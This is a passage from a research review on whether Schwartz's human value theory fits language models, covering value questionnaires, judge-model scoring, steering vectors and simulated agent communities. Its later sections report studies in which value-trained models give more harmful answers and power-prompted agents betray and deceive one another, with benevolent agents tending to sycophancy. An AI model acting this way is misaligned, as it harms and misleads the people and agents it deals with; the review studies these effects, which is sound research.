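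Across the 17 models with complete data, the order of the ten values in the ratings correlated at 0.73 with their order in the choices, but at 0.43 with their order in free answers. Didenko and colleagues report from the same study that the typical correlation between the PVQ-40 and free answers was 0.04 in the 14 models that could be compared.

Some of this disagreement comes from the software that scores the free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same texts with five methods and used one of them, a classifier that reads each sentence separately, as the reference. When the same classifier read whole answers, it picked the same top value 82% of the time. FULCRA's scorer did so for 32% of answers and the method based on ValueLlama for 31%. These two also register opposition to a value, while the classifier detects only whether the value is present. An answer that criticises blind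 obedience can thus score high on conformity with the classifier and low with the other two. The ValueLlama method found no value in nearly half the answers.

Three people annotated 200 of the answers, and FULCRA's scorer came closest to their majority judgement. Because the scorers add errors, the low correlations between questionnaires and free answers can't be used to measure how inconsistent the models are. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep profiles from different tasks separate and treat the task and scorer as part of what they measure. So two free-text profiles are comparable only if they come from the same scorer, prompts and kind of situation.

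### How well models recognise values

A judge model can't score a text correctly unless it recognises the value in it. Many of the same researchers tested this skill directly in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026). They gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each basic value, and asked them to rank the three values that best fit each text. One text expressing self-direction, for example, recommends studying and gaining knowledge on your own. They excluded one model from the main analysis because it often gave unusable answers.

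The first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9% right. People also find the task hard. The two annotators who read each text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time.

The errors partly follow the value circle. Confusions between neighbouring values accounted for 50.9% of them, compared with 24.4% expected from how often each model used each label. Confusions between opposite values accounted for only 6.4%. Combining the ten values into four higher-order groups would still leave 55.5% of the errors, because these crossed from one group to another. They include most confusions between values that aren't neighbours, as well as confusions between neighbours that belong to different groups, such as security and power.

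Many confusions also went mainly one way. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts (concern for everyone) as benevolence (care for particular people), but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They often labelled conformity as security and tradition as conformity, and they confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions. As a result, the combined profile overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. The pattern varied greatly between models. One coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

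These figures may overstate how well the models perform, because the researchers kept only texts on which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini had already agreed, and then chose the clearest. But the prompt gave only the names of the values, and definitions might have helped. A judge model also has to decide whether a text supports or opposes the value, which this test didn't cover.

One-way errors mislead most when a researcher interprets a single profile on its own. A judge that mislabels universalism as benevolence would make an agent seem devoted to the people it deals with when it had written about fairness to strangers. Comparing two sets of texts with the same judge, as *Lessons Without Borders?* does with human and model morals, is safer because the judge makes the same kind of mistake on both. Even then, it would inflate benevolence more for whichever set contains more universalism. Researchers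 can check for this by having people label a sample from each set and counting the judge's errors in each.

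## Whether the value circle appears in language models

Most of the evidence for the value circle in people comes from correlations across respondents. For example, people who give tradition high priority tend to give stimulation low priority. A language model is a single respondent, and correlations can't be calculated from one set of ten ratings. Researchers looking for the circle in a model therefore have to decide what to vary to get multiple sets of ratings.

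### What varies when there is only one model

The simplest option is to give the same model the same questionnaire many times. But its answers may hardly change, and if a value gets the same score in every run, researchers can't calculate its correlations with other values. When answers do change, the differences come from random sampling among likely words and may not resemble the differences between a cautious person and an adventurous one.

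Researchers can create larger differences by telling the model to answer as different people, but the result then depends on how those people are described. Researchers could also treat different models as the respondents, but frontier models have such similar profiles that there would be little variation to correlate. A third option is to compare directions in a model's activations instead of its answers. This requires only one model, because researchers can measure the angles between its steering vectors for the ten values.

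A circle across personas would show that a model has learned which values tend to go together in people, but not that its own priorities are organised that way. *Value Faces* (2026) found this circular pattern in people's conversations, where ratings of neighbouring values correlated at 0.26 and ratings of opposing values at −0.17. An equivalent test of a model would need variation in its ordinary behaviour across a large set of conversations in which nobody had assigned it any values.

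### Answers within one conversation

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of prompt for creating respondents. Each of six models released in 2023 and 2024 completed the PVQ-RR 300 times with each kind of prompt at each of two temperatures, with all 57 portraits in one conversation each time. The researchers correlated the 19 narrower values across the 300 conversations, used multidimensional scaling to draw a map, and rotated it to fit one based on people from 49 cultural groups. The table shows the remaining misfit, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no match.

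| What the prompt adds to the instructions | Misfit, all models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short persona written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value to hold | 0.10–0.23 |

Without a persona, the models' answers varied little and the maps were poor. In this condition, GPT-4 also ranked obeying rules first of the 19 values (people rank it 16th) and caring for people close to oneself 18th (people rank it first).

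Prompts that named a value worked best overall. They took their wording from a different questionnaire, so they described the same values as the portraits without repeating the portraits' wording. In three of the six models, however, another type of prompt did about as well at the higher temperature. GPT-4 had a misfit of 0.22 both with a named value and with personas it had written. Gemma 2 9B had 0.11 with a named value and 0.12 with only a surname, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details (0.15) than with a named value (0.17). Some models can therefore produce a human-like map even when the prompt doesn't name a value.

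Rozen and colleagues also examined how naming one value affected the other 18. Models rated the named value highest, gave its neighbours similar scores, and gave lower scores to values farther around the circle. In five of the six models, the scores followed a smooth wave around the circle.

This pattern is enough to produce a circle. Suppose a model rates each value by the cosine of its angle from the named one, giving 1 to the named value, 0 to a value a quarter of the way round, and −1 to the opposite value. If the values are evenly spaced and researchers name each equally often, the correlation between any two values will be exactly the cosine of the angle between them, and multidimensional scaling would draw a perfect circle. If the model raised only the named value and left the other 18 unchanged, every pair would correlate at −0.06 and there would be no circle.

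The result is informative because the models changed their ratings of values that the prompt didn't mention, in roughly the order the circle predicts. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models implicitly understand how human values are structured. This seems right, but a model can understand that structure without having to choose between goals. The questionnaire allowed a model to give every portrait the highest rating.

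### Populations made from value prompts

Yehudai and colleagues used a similar method with the ten original values and seven models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B. Each model completed the PVQ-40 questionnaire 100 times with each of ten value prompts. The researchers combined the answers into simulated populations, mapped the correlations, and compared each map with a human one. They calculated similarity as 100 × (1 − misfit).

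| Simulated population | Average similarity to the human map |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the ten value prompts | 79.4 |
| Human shares, leaving out people with no dominant value | 80.9 |
| Human shares, with that group divided equally among the values | 81.8 |
| Human shares, with an uninstructed model for that group | 82.8 |
| Larger shares for prompts that gave the most human-like structure | 78.8 |

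Scores for individual models ranged from 71 to 88, and larger models didn't consistently score higher. On the same scale, the value prompts of Rozen and colleagues would score between 77 and 90. Chance can't plausibly explain such scores, because ten values placed in random order on a perfect circle would average below 20 in similarity to the correctly ordered circle.

Using data on how common each value is in human populations, instead of equal shares, raised the average by at most 3.4 points. Most of the structure therefore comes from how the models respond to the ten prompts.

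The prompts also affected answers to questions that weren't about values. Yehudai and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality. In Qwen3, prompts for conservation and openness to change produced negatively correlated patterns of agreement, and so did prompts for self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Models given conservation or self-enhancement prompts agreed more with conservative political statements, which matches research on people.

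Next, the researchers compared how values relate to behaviour in models and in people. They calculated the correlation between each value and each behaviour in a simulated population, then measured how well these correlations agreed with the equivalent human correlations from published studies. Agreement averaged 0.78 for a game in which players divide money between themselves and others, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality traits, 0.45 for choosing which charities to support and 0.39 for general helpfulness. These figures measure whether the relationships have a similar pattern, but not whether they are equally strong. A model could therefore score highly even if every value affected its behaviour far more than it does in people.

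The models also received the same value prompt before both questionnaires, so a model told to value power may rate power highly and then keep the money simply because both answers suit the character. To test whether models could work without a named value, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the prompt with a PVQ-40 that a model had completed while following that prompt. Average agreement with the human relationships fell from 0.59 to 0.42. It stayed at 0.68 for GPT-OSS-120B, but three of the seven models, including Qwen3, fell below 0.20. Some models can evidently infer a person's behavior from their ratings, while others need to be told which value matters.

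### Directions inside a model

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle in model activations. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and another that is neutral towards it. They used 20 values: Schwartz's 19 plus an objectivity category that other researchers had added.

The simplest way to find a steering vector is to average the model's activations for answers that express a value and subtract the average for neutral answers. A variant does this with sparse features, more specific patterns that a separate network extracts from the activations. Both methods depend on how the model represents the two kinds of answer. Other methods train a vector until adding it to the activations makes the model choose the desired answer, so they can produce any direction that has this effect.

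To compare the vectors with the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 from each and calculated the cosine of the angle between every pair. On an evenly spaced circle of 20 values, this cosine should be 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table gives the rank correlation between the observed and expected cosines in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B model.

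| How the direction was found | Before instruction tuning | Same, paraphrased texts | Same, more texts with only one value | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Difference in sparse features | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Trained on output (OPT) | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
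| Trained on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The averaging methods showed a partial circle. It also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, and it was clearer in larger models of the same family. In the Qwen3.5 family, the correlation for the difference of averages rose from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. Paraphrasing every question and answer changed the result little, so the exact wording can't explain it.

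The labels partly explain this result, because many of the source arguments had labels for several values. If one argument is an example of both benevolence and universalism, the two vectors will become more similar regardless of how the model represents those values. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations in Qwen fell by up to 0.20. Only about half of the arguments in that dataset had a single label, so a stricter test might lower the correlations further.

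The reported p-values, some below one in a trillion, also overstate the certainty. They are valid only if the 190 pairs are independent, but all the pairs come from the same 20 vectors. A fairer test would shuffle the names of the values many times and count how often a random order fits at least as well.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar structure by comparing directions for values that a model expresses unprompted with directions for values that it is told to express. In the part that the two sets of directions shared, the ten values grouped into Schwartz's higher-order categories, and two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation. There was no circle in the part that differed between them. This suggests that the circle belongs to a general representation of what the values mean, which the model uses whether or not it is told to express a value.

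### Whether steering one value moves the others

A circle among steering vectors would be more useful to a designer if it predicted the side effects of steering. Abootorabi and colleagues steered models towards each value and measured how often they chose the answers that expressed each of the other 19. With the averaging methods and their variants, the effects tended to weaken with distance around the circle from the steered value. The rank correlation between closeness and effect was 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. For the vectors trained on output, the correlation was at most 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama.

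In Qwen, the two kinds of vector raised the intended value about equally well. The trained vectors increased the share of matching answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and the others by 9.4 to 11.7. So a vector can make an agent favour security without shifting the neighbouring values as Schwartz's theory predicts. A designer who relies on the circle to anticipate side effects should check that the steering method preserves it.

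The paper describes steering as raising compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the measurements are relative. The researchers first subtracted the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each measured value, so an opposing value counts as suppressed if it rises less than expected. For example, if steering towards achievement raised power by eight points and benevolence by two, benevolence could have a negative score after the subtraction even though the model chose benevolent answers more often than before.

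### People and models sort the same statements

Questionnaires and steering tests let a respondent favour every value. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, prevented this with a Q-sort, in which respondents rank statements by priority, with a fixed number of places at each level. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements covering Schwartz's values into nine columns. Each end column had room for eight statements and the middle one for 28. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and software divided their rankings into the same columns.

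The people's answers formed three typical viewpoints, which the researchers called "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". Each statement's positions in the three viewpoints were its coordinates on a human map. For the models, the coordinates came from differences between repeated runs. The model maps had little in common with the human map. After rotation, their coordinates correlated at only 0.04 to 0.37, and the distances between statements at −0.04 to 0.18.

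This is weaker evidence against the circle than it seems. The human map shows how people with different outlooks disagree, while the model map shows how one model's answers vary. Even if a model had learned the circle perfectly, there would be no reason to expect its answers to vary along it. The human map also comes from 35 people's viewpoints, and the study compared the models with those viewpoints instead of with Schwartz's circle.

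Two Qwen3 models gave the same ranking in all ten runs at both temperatures, and Gemini 3 Flash did so at temperature 0, which left no variation to map. This consistency may not reflect firm priorities, since a model that always returned the statements in their original order would be just as consistent.

The most important result is that GPT-5.1 ranked 140 statements very differently when Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instructions. Its average rankings under the original and paraphrased instructions correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. They ran each version only three times, but a change this large suggests that the model had no settled order for the statements. If so, it may have no stable unprompted priorities in which to look for a circle. The poor results that Rozen and colleagues got without personas also suggest this.

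### The true circle against a random one

A method that benefits from Schwartz's circle might benefit equally from any circle. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested this with DeBERTa, a small language model they trained to identify the 19 values in sentences. They compared Schwartz's circle with a circle of the same values in random order, and with a network based on how often values occurred together in the training data.

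One experiment penalised the model during training for assigning probability to values far from the correct ones. Schwartz's circle reduced this kind of error from 0.134 to 0.131, but a circle with the values in random order reduced it to 0.127. The small improvement therefore did not depend on Schwartz's order, though without the random control it would have looked like support for his theory.

In another experiment they left the trained model unchanged and adjusted its final choice of labels, making neighbouring values easier to choose together and opposing values harder. Only the true circle clearly reduced a combined measure of how badly the labels fitted the circle, from 0.563 to 0.548, while the random circle and the network left it at about 0.563. Accuracy hardly changed, and the method altered the labels of only about 2.5% of sentences.

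This advantage is partly built in, because the measure uses Schwartz's circle, and a method that applies the same circle should do better on it than one that applies a random order. Higher accuracy would have been stronger evidence that the values people express in text follow the circle, but accuracy did not improve.

### Why a model might reproduce the circle

Models may produce a circle because they organise priorities as people do, but they could also produce one from similarities in meaning between the descriptions of values, or from training text about Schwartz's theory.

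Similarity in meaning between questionnaire items explains much of the value circle. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, found much of the human structure without asking a model to answer any questions. They converted the 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Raw embeddings of questionnaire items all look similar because the items share a style, so they subtracted the average embedding from each one. The similarities between the 19 values then correlated at 0.74 with the correlations in people's answers, and a map of the values was roughly circular. Items for the same value were slightly more consistent than in human data, with an average alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.70.

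This gives a baseline for the other studies. When Pellert and colleagues fitted their map to human data from the same 49 groups that Rozen and colleagues used, its two dimensions matched the human ones at 0.88 and 0.82. The maps from value prompts correlated with the human map at 0.87 to 0.95. The measures differ slightly, but value prompts seem to have added only a little to what the questionnaire's text already contains.

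Similarity of meaning is a less convincing explanation for opposition between values. *semanticfa* (2026) compared embeddings of personality questionnaire items with answers from 874,434 people. The similarity between two items' embeddings correlated at 0.46 with the correlation between people's answers to them. Embedding similarity rose steeply as the correlations between answers became more positive, but barely changed as they became more negative. If the same is true of values, a model that relied only on similarity of meaning should reproduce the links between neighbouring values better than the conflicts between opposing ones.

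Schwartz's theory also appears in models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the PVQ-40. On the PVQ-40, the models filled in a missing keyword correctly for 57% of items and matched items to the ten values with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When told to produce a particular score, they missed it by an average of 0.35 points on the six-point scale, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

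Most of these abilities don't require memorisation, though. A model that has never seen the questionnaire could still link "having a good time" to hedonism. When Han and colleagues gave models only an item's number and asked for its text, their answers were no closer to the original than Schwartz's general definition of the value. The keyword test is better evidence of memorisation, but even models near the bottom of the group got 41% right. The study shows that models know how the questionnaire works, which would let them produce a circle on request, but not that this knowledge produces the circle in other experiments.

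Yeste and Rosso asked Qwen2.5-72B to identify values in sentences, with and without a description of the circle. The description reduced the misfit between the model's labels and the circle from 0.576 to 0.563, but made the labels slightly less accurate. This suggests that knowing the theory can shift a model's output at least a little towards the circle without improving its understanding of the text.

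### Telling the explanations apart

Comparison with a shuffled circle can rule out chance, but it can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict the true order. Paraphrasing can rule out only the exact wording as the cause. Researchers need cases in which the explanations make different predictions.

Hedonism and stimulation are one such case. They lay closer together in the embeddings of Pellert and colleagues than in people's answers. If a model's answers also put them too close together, the model is probably relying on similarity in meaning. Researchers could extend this test to all 171 pairs of the 19 values by statistically controlling for text similarity and checking whether the remaining pattern in the model's answers still matches the human correlations.

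Researchers could also use texts whose wording reveals less about the value they represent. Song and colleagues found that PVQ-40 items for the same value resemble each other more than items for different values do, but that the responses in Value Portrait hardly show this difference. This may be why the models' response probabilities showed no pattern by value, and it suggests that some of the structure in questionnaires comes from their wording.

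Researchers could test whether models are repeating Schwartz's theory by comparing their answers with both the textbook circle and human data. In several groups of countries, there is a wide gap between power and security in people's values, and in some poorer countries the circle flattens. A model that relied on the theory would space the values evenly for every population. A model that had learned from how people talk about their lives might reproduce the gaps and give a flatter circle when answering as people from Turkey or Romania. A more expensive test would be to train a model on text with every description of the theory removed.

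None of these tests would show that a model's own priorities compete as people's do. To show that, researchers would have to change one value and observe decisions in which it isn't at stake, much as Maio and colleagues did with people. For example, they could steer an agent towards achievement, then ask it to choose between lending its emergency budget to a struggling colleague (benevolence) and keeping it in reserve (security). Neither option serves achievement, but security is closer to it on the circle than benevolence is. If the agent's priorities are organised like a person's, the steering should make it keep the money more often. The researchers would also have to present the choice without naming the values, so that the agent couldn't get the answer from the values' descriptions.

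## What assigned values do to safety and to groups of agents

Giving an agent a value profile may have side effects. An agent told to value power, for example, might respond differently to a dangerous request or treat other agents worse. Researchers have looked for these effects by giving harmful instructions to value-trained models and by putting agents with assigned values into simulated communities.

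### Harmful answers from single models

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, used Kang and colleagues' method to train Llama-2 7B on 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme profiles, which gave one value or one higher-order group the top score of 6 and everything else a 1. The other 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey, the ten who most resembled each extreme. The trained models matched their target profiles only roughly, and their answers to the PVQ-40 were typically off by about 1.4 points on the six-point scale.

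The researchers first gave the models 3,000 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic text and sampled ten continuations of each. On average, the value-trained models produced at least one toxic continuation for 30.9% of the openings, compared with 17.0% for the original model. Training on general instructions lowered the figure to about 5%, and training on dialogue summaries left it almost unchanged, so further training doesn't always make a model more toxic.

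The training arguments were not toxic; a classifier rated only five of more than 8,000 as even possibly toxic. But they were about divisive social issues, and learning to argue might make a model more aggressive whatever its value profile. A control model trained on the same arguments without a target profile would have tested this.

Choi and colleagues gave the models 1,030 harmful instructions in 25 categories and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They then used regression to relate the harmfulness of the answers to the importance of each value in the target profile. The table lists the associations they discuss.

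| Value | More harm in | Less harm in |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Security | – | Financial advice |
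| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |

Choi and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a value profile behaves like a person with that profile. In studies of people, hedonism is associated with delinquency, and people who value security commit less tax evasion and fraud. Other explanations are less convincing. To explain the link between achievement and sexual content, the researchers cite a finding that students with lower academic achievement become sexually active earlier, but doing well at school is different from valuing success. They find the link between universalism and deception hard to explain, and suggest that the models may have complied because doing so seemed to serve the common good.

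For two values, they point to the training data instead. Many of the arguments labelled with power said that violence must be prevented, and both sides of a debate labelled with stimulation took a hard line on crime. Different training arguments might reverse these results. There are also 250 pairs of values and categories, and about 12 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so no single entry in the table deserves much confidence.

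The researchers also told models to disregard the value linked to a type of harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, disregarding universalism lowered the value-trained models' harm score for deception from 3.43 to 2.69, while an instruction to be safe lowered it to 2.91. In three newer models without assigned values, the safety instruction worked better than the instruction to disregard a value in seven of nine comparisons. The researchers did not test an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, which might also have made the models more cautious.

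### A community with too little food

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, used CIVA, a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents, to study groups. (A different team asked 106 models World Values Survey questions.) Each day, the agents observe their surroundings, exchange messages and decide what to do. They can choose a workplace, explore, stay idle or use resources to create a new agent. They can also give resources away, attack another agent or propose merging two factories. They remember only the last three days.

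Three factories with a combined capacity of 25 units a day supply all new resources. A factory with *n* workers produces its capacity multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6))), and its workers share the output equally. Each agent starts with about eight units, uses about one a day and dies when it runs out.

These numbers make scarcity almost unavoidable. If the 25 agents spread evenly across the three factories, the factories run at about 67% of capacity and produce 16.7 units, while the agents consume 25. Even if the agents merged the factories and all worked together, they would produce only 24.9.

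The rules also make attacking low-risk. An attack between equally rich agents succeeds half the time, and an attacker with one extra unit succeeds 73% of the time. A successful attacker takes everything the victim has and the victim disappears, but a failed attack has no effect.

The main outcome is the average population over the run as a share of the starting population:

nAUP = (1/T) × Σ (N_t / N_0)

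Here T is the number of days, N_t is the population on day t and N_0 is the starting population. A community that stays at 25 throughout scores 1, and one that stays at 25 for half the run and then dies out at once scores 0.5.

### Which values kept the community alive

The researchers used value prompts to raise or lower one value in every agent, and ran each condition three times. Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, while emphasising either kept it stable. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Removing tradition made the population boom early and then level off, and conformity had almost no effect. The pattern was similar with a model from Mistral, and the benevolence result also held in a community of 100 agents.

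"Removing" a value often meant assigning its opposite. The prompt against benevolence described an agent "focusing on your own advantage and disregarding their well-being", the prompt against power promoted equality, and the one against tradition promoted innovation. GPT-4o already scored 5.5 out of 6 on benevolence, so emphasising it raised the score only to 5.9, while removing it lowered the score to 1.2. The collapse therefore shows the effect of making agents actively selfish, a much larger change than giving benevolence slightly less weight.

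Zhang and colleagues measured how easily the community could collapse by starting it with 3 to 33 agents, half of them with a value prompt, and estimating how the population tended to change at each size. The population had a stable high level and a lower tipping point, below which it tended to shrink. The further apart these two levels are, the more agents the community can lose and still recover.

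| Condition | Distance between stable level and tipping point |
|---|---|
| No value prompt | 19.0 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 |
| Without power | 11.2 |
| Without tradition | 21.4 |

Removing the power value made the community more fragile, but emphasising it also did harm. In the logs, agents without the power value opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. A designer who sees ambitious agents cause trouble can't assume that removing all ambition will help.

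### How many agents it takes

Zhang and colleagues also gave a value prompt to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agents in communities of 15. Outcomes often changed abruptly between two of these levels. In the main results, the abrupt change came at around 25% for removing benevolence and 75% for emphasising power, and for most values a share of 50% had a disproportionately large effect. But in the more detailed account, the change for benevolence and tradition came at about 50%, and emphasising power already brought the population measure close to zero at around 50%.

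The experiment used five levels with three runs at each, which is too few to locate a threshold precisely. But it shows that the effect of adding one more selfish or domineering agent depends on how many there already are. For instance, emphasising benevolence in every agent gave nearly twice the population score of emphasising it in 75% of them.

### Betrayal, deception and sycophancy

GPT-5 counted seven kinds of behaviour in the logs. Emphasising power correlated with betrayal and deception (0.87 for both), while removing power correlated negatively with them (−0.87 for betrayal and −0.97 for deception). In one run, a power-seeking agent invited another to join "a guaranteed attack" on a third, then attacked the agent it had invited. An agent without benevolence sent a gift to strengthen an alliance and later attacked the same ally with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

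Some of the other correlations are more surprising. Benevolence correlated with sycophancy (0.79), perhaps because benevolent agents try to please whoever they are talking to. Tradition correlated with cooperation (0.93), and so did even power (0.67). The link between power and cooperation may be partly a matter of definition, since agents that want to dominate others also form alliances to do it.

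These correlations show how consistently a behaviour changed with the value, but not by how much. Without a value prompt, about 90% of all acts of cooperation and betrayal were cooperative. Emphasising tradition raised this to nearly 100%, and emphasising power lowered it to about 70%. Tradition also made resources more equal but slightly reduced the population. Judging by the logs, traditional agents were slow to accept newcomers, which could limit the community's growth even though they cooperated well with one another.

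Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A prompt has only a temporary effect and doesn't reliably change one value without changing others. The scarcity in CIVA makes cooperative values such as benevolence especially important, so the results may not apply where resources are plentiful or institutions enforce rules. The thresholds depend on the model, and nearly all the runs used GPT-4o. The labelling model may also share biases with the agents, although a manual check of 30 log extracts found no errors.

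### How one agent's values spread

In CIVA, the researchers decided which agents had a value prompt, but agents can also influence one another. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this influence. (Despite the name, their method is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' *VALUEFLOW*.) An agent reads five other agents' answers to a yes–no question about a value, then gives its own. Some of the five have instructions to strongly support or reject the value. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers fit a line:

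agent's score = β × average score of the answers it read + constant

If β is 0.5, the agent's score moves by two points when the average of the others moves by four. Across the 56 values of the Schwartz Value Survey, the average β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B.

Confident language accounts for only part of this influence. When the other agents sounded assertive but had no value instruction, the agent's answers moved about a third as far. The prompt given to the agent may also contribute, because it referred to the other answers as "solutions" and requested an "updated answer", which encourages a change.

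How much changing one agent affected the final answers also depended on its position in the group. The effect was larger when the agent was central or when its answers could reach more of the others, and smaller when it also read many answers from unchanged agents, which diluted the instruction. A company that sends all its agents' work through one coordinator should therefore check the coordinator's values most carefully.

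Liu, Liu and Shen tested a more realistic chain in which one agent planned an opinion piece, a second drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner had a value instruction. When it valued detachment from worldly concerns, the final text scored 6.89 out of 7 for that value, compared with 3.00 without the instruction. The score for national security rose from 4.00 to 7.00. A value can therefore pass through agents that never see the instruction, but in this test the drafter had to follow the outline and the reviser had to add no new claims. An agent that had to check the plan might have removed more of the planner's influence.

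### Whether assigned profiles survive conversation

If agents influence one another this easily, assigned profiles might disappear after a few conversations. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found that many profiles were never expressed. They based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as retirement age and remote work. The profiles used Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions instead of Schwartz's ten values.

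A judge model assessed each persona's first two conversations and then its whole history, which averaged about six conversations. Under the stricter criterion, the share of personas that expressed their assigned profile at the start was only 44.2% with GPT-4o, 44.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.1% with the small model Gemma-4-E4B. Only 1.9% to 6.4% drifted later.

This low drift is compatible with the strong influence in *ValueFlow*, where the agents had no assigned profile and read answers from agents instructed to take an extreme position. In the conversations, each agent had a persona and a memory of its own earlier views, and its partner's position was usually less extreme.

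A persuasive communication style was the strongest predictor of failing to express the profile. Atif and colleagues suggest that an agent trying to persuade uses the arguments the model rates as most effective instead of arguments that fit its profile. Removing details such as age, religion and occupation raised the success rate to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. But this test used only 82 personas, spread evenly across the possible profiles, so it included a smaller share of personas with moderate views, which the models represented poorly. In the main experiment, personas balanced on both dimensions made up 19.8% of the assigned profiles but only 6.6% to 13.0% of the final ones.

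### The loss of diversity

A group can also lose its variety of values even if each agent represents its own culture fairly well. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents answer 223 World Values Survey questions as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They defined diversity as the average distance between two agents' answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (as different as possible).

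The most common human answers in the five countries had a diversity score of 44.1. All 18 models scored lower, from 20.4 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 25.1. Using different models for different countries added at most 1.65 points. The human score may overstate the real differences between countries, because two countries with nearly the same spread of opinion can have different most common answers.

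When the agents could see one another's previous answers, diversity fell in every group tested, by an average of 1.27 points after one round. Further rounds never restored it. Each agent's match to its own country usually improved slightly, so a designer who checked agents one at a time could miss the loss of diversity.

In a final test, agents divided a public budget by voting for four of 13 projects. The most diverse group spread its votes much more widely than the least diverse one. But the two groups represented different countries, so diversity may not have caused the wider spread.

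### Whether neighbouring values have similar effects

If these effects followed the value circle, they should decline steadily on both sides of the value with the most positive effect. The population results from CIVA don't fit this pattern. In order around the circle, emphasising power reduces the population, security supports it, conformity makes almost no difference, tradition reduces it and benevolence supports it. Conformity and benevolence, the values on either side of tradition, therefore have better effects than tradition does.

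The table shows the average β for each basic value in Qwen3-8B, in the order of the circle.

| Self-direction | Stimulation | Hedonism | Achievement | Power | Security | Conformity | Tradition | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.424 | 0.632 | 0.601 | 0.624 | 0.483 | 0.679 | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Neighbouring values on the circle differ by 0.14 on average, slightly more than the 0.12 average for all pairs. Stimulation was the easiest value to influence, while hedonism, next to it, tied with universalism as the hardest. The hedonism figure is less reliable than most because it comes from only two survey values. Benevolence and universalism do resemble each other, which is why self-transcendence was the hardest of the four higher-order values to shift.

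The results for harmful answers also don't follow the circle, where neighbouring values should have similar effects. Achievement lies between power and hedonism, yet it was associated with less hate speech and less sexual content, while power was associated with more hate speech and hedonism with more sexual content. The results for betrayal in CIVA fit the theory better, since power increased betrayal, while benevolence, which lies almost opposite power, reduced it.

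One reason for the poor fit may be that the prompts in CIVA didn't reliably change related values. When Zhang and colleagues checked the prompts with questionnaires, only 47% to 51% of the related values moved in the direction expected from human data, about what chance would give if each value was equally likely to rise or fall. Some were already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Outcomes also depend on more than motives. Tradition and benevolence can both make agents cooperate, but a community that needs new members will do worse if tradition also makes its agents distrust newcomers. A designer who replaces benevolence with tradition because they are neighbours on the circle could therefore get agents that treat one another well while their community shrinks.

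## How well a theory of human values fits language models

Researchers often choose Schwartz's theory for models because of its record with people. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which ranks the values of eight models from forced choices, gives three reasons: the ten values cover every type of motive, the theory defines how they relate, and researchers have validated it in 82 countries. The theory could meet all three conditions for people and still describe models badly. The step from people to models needs further premises:

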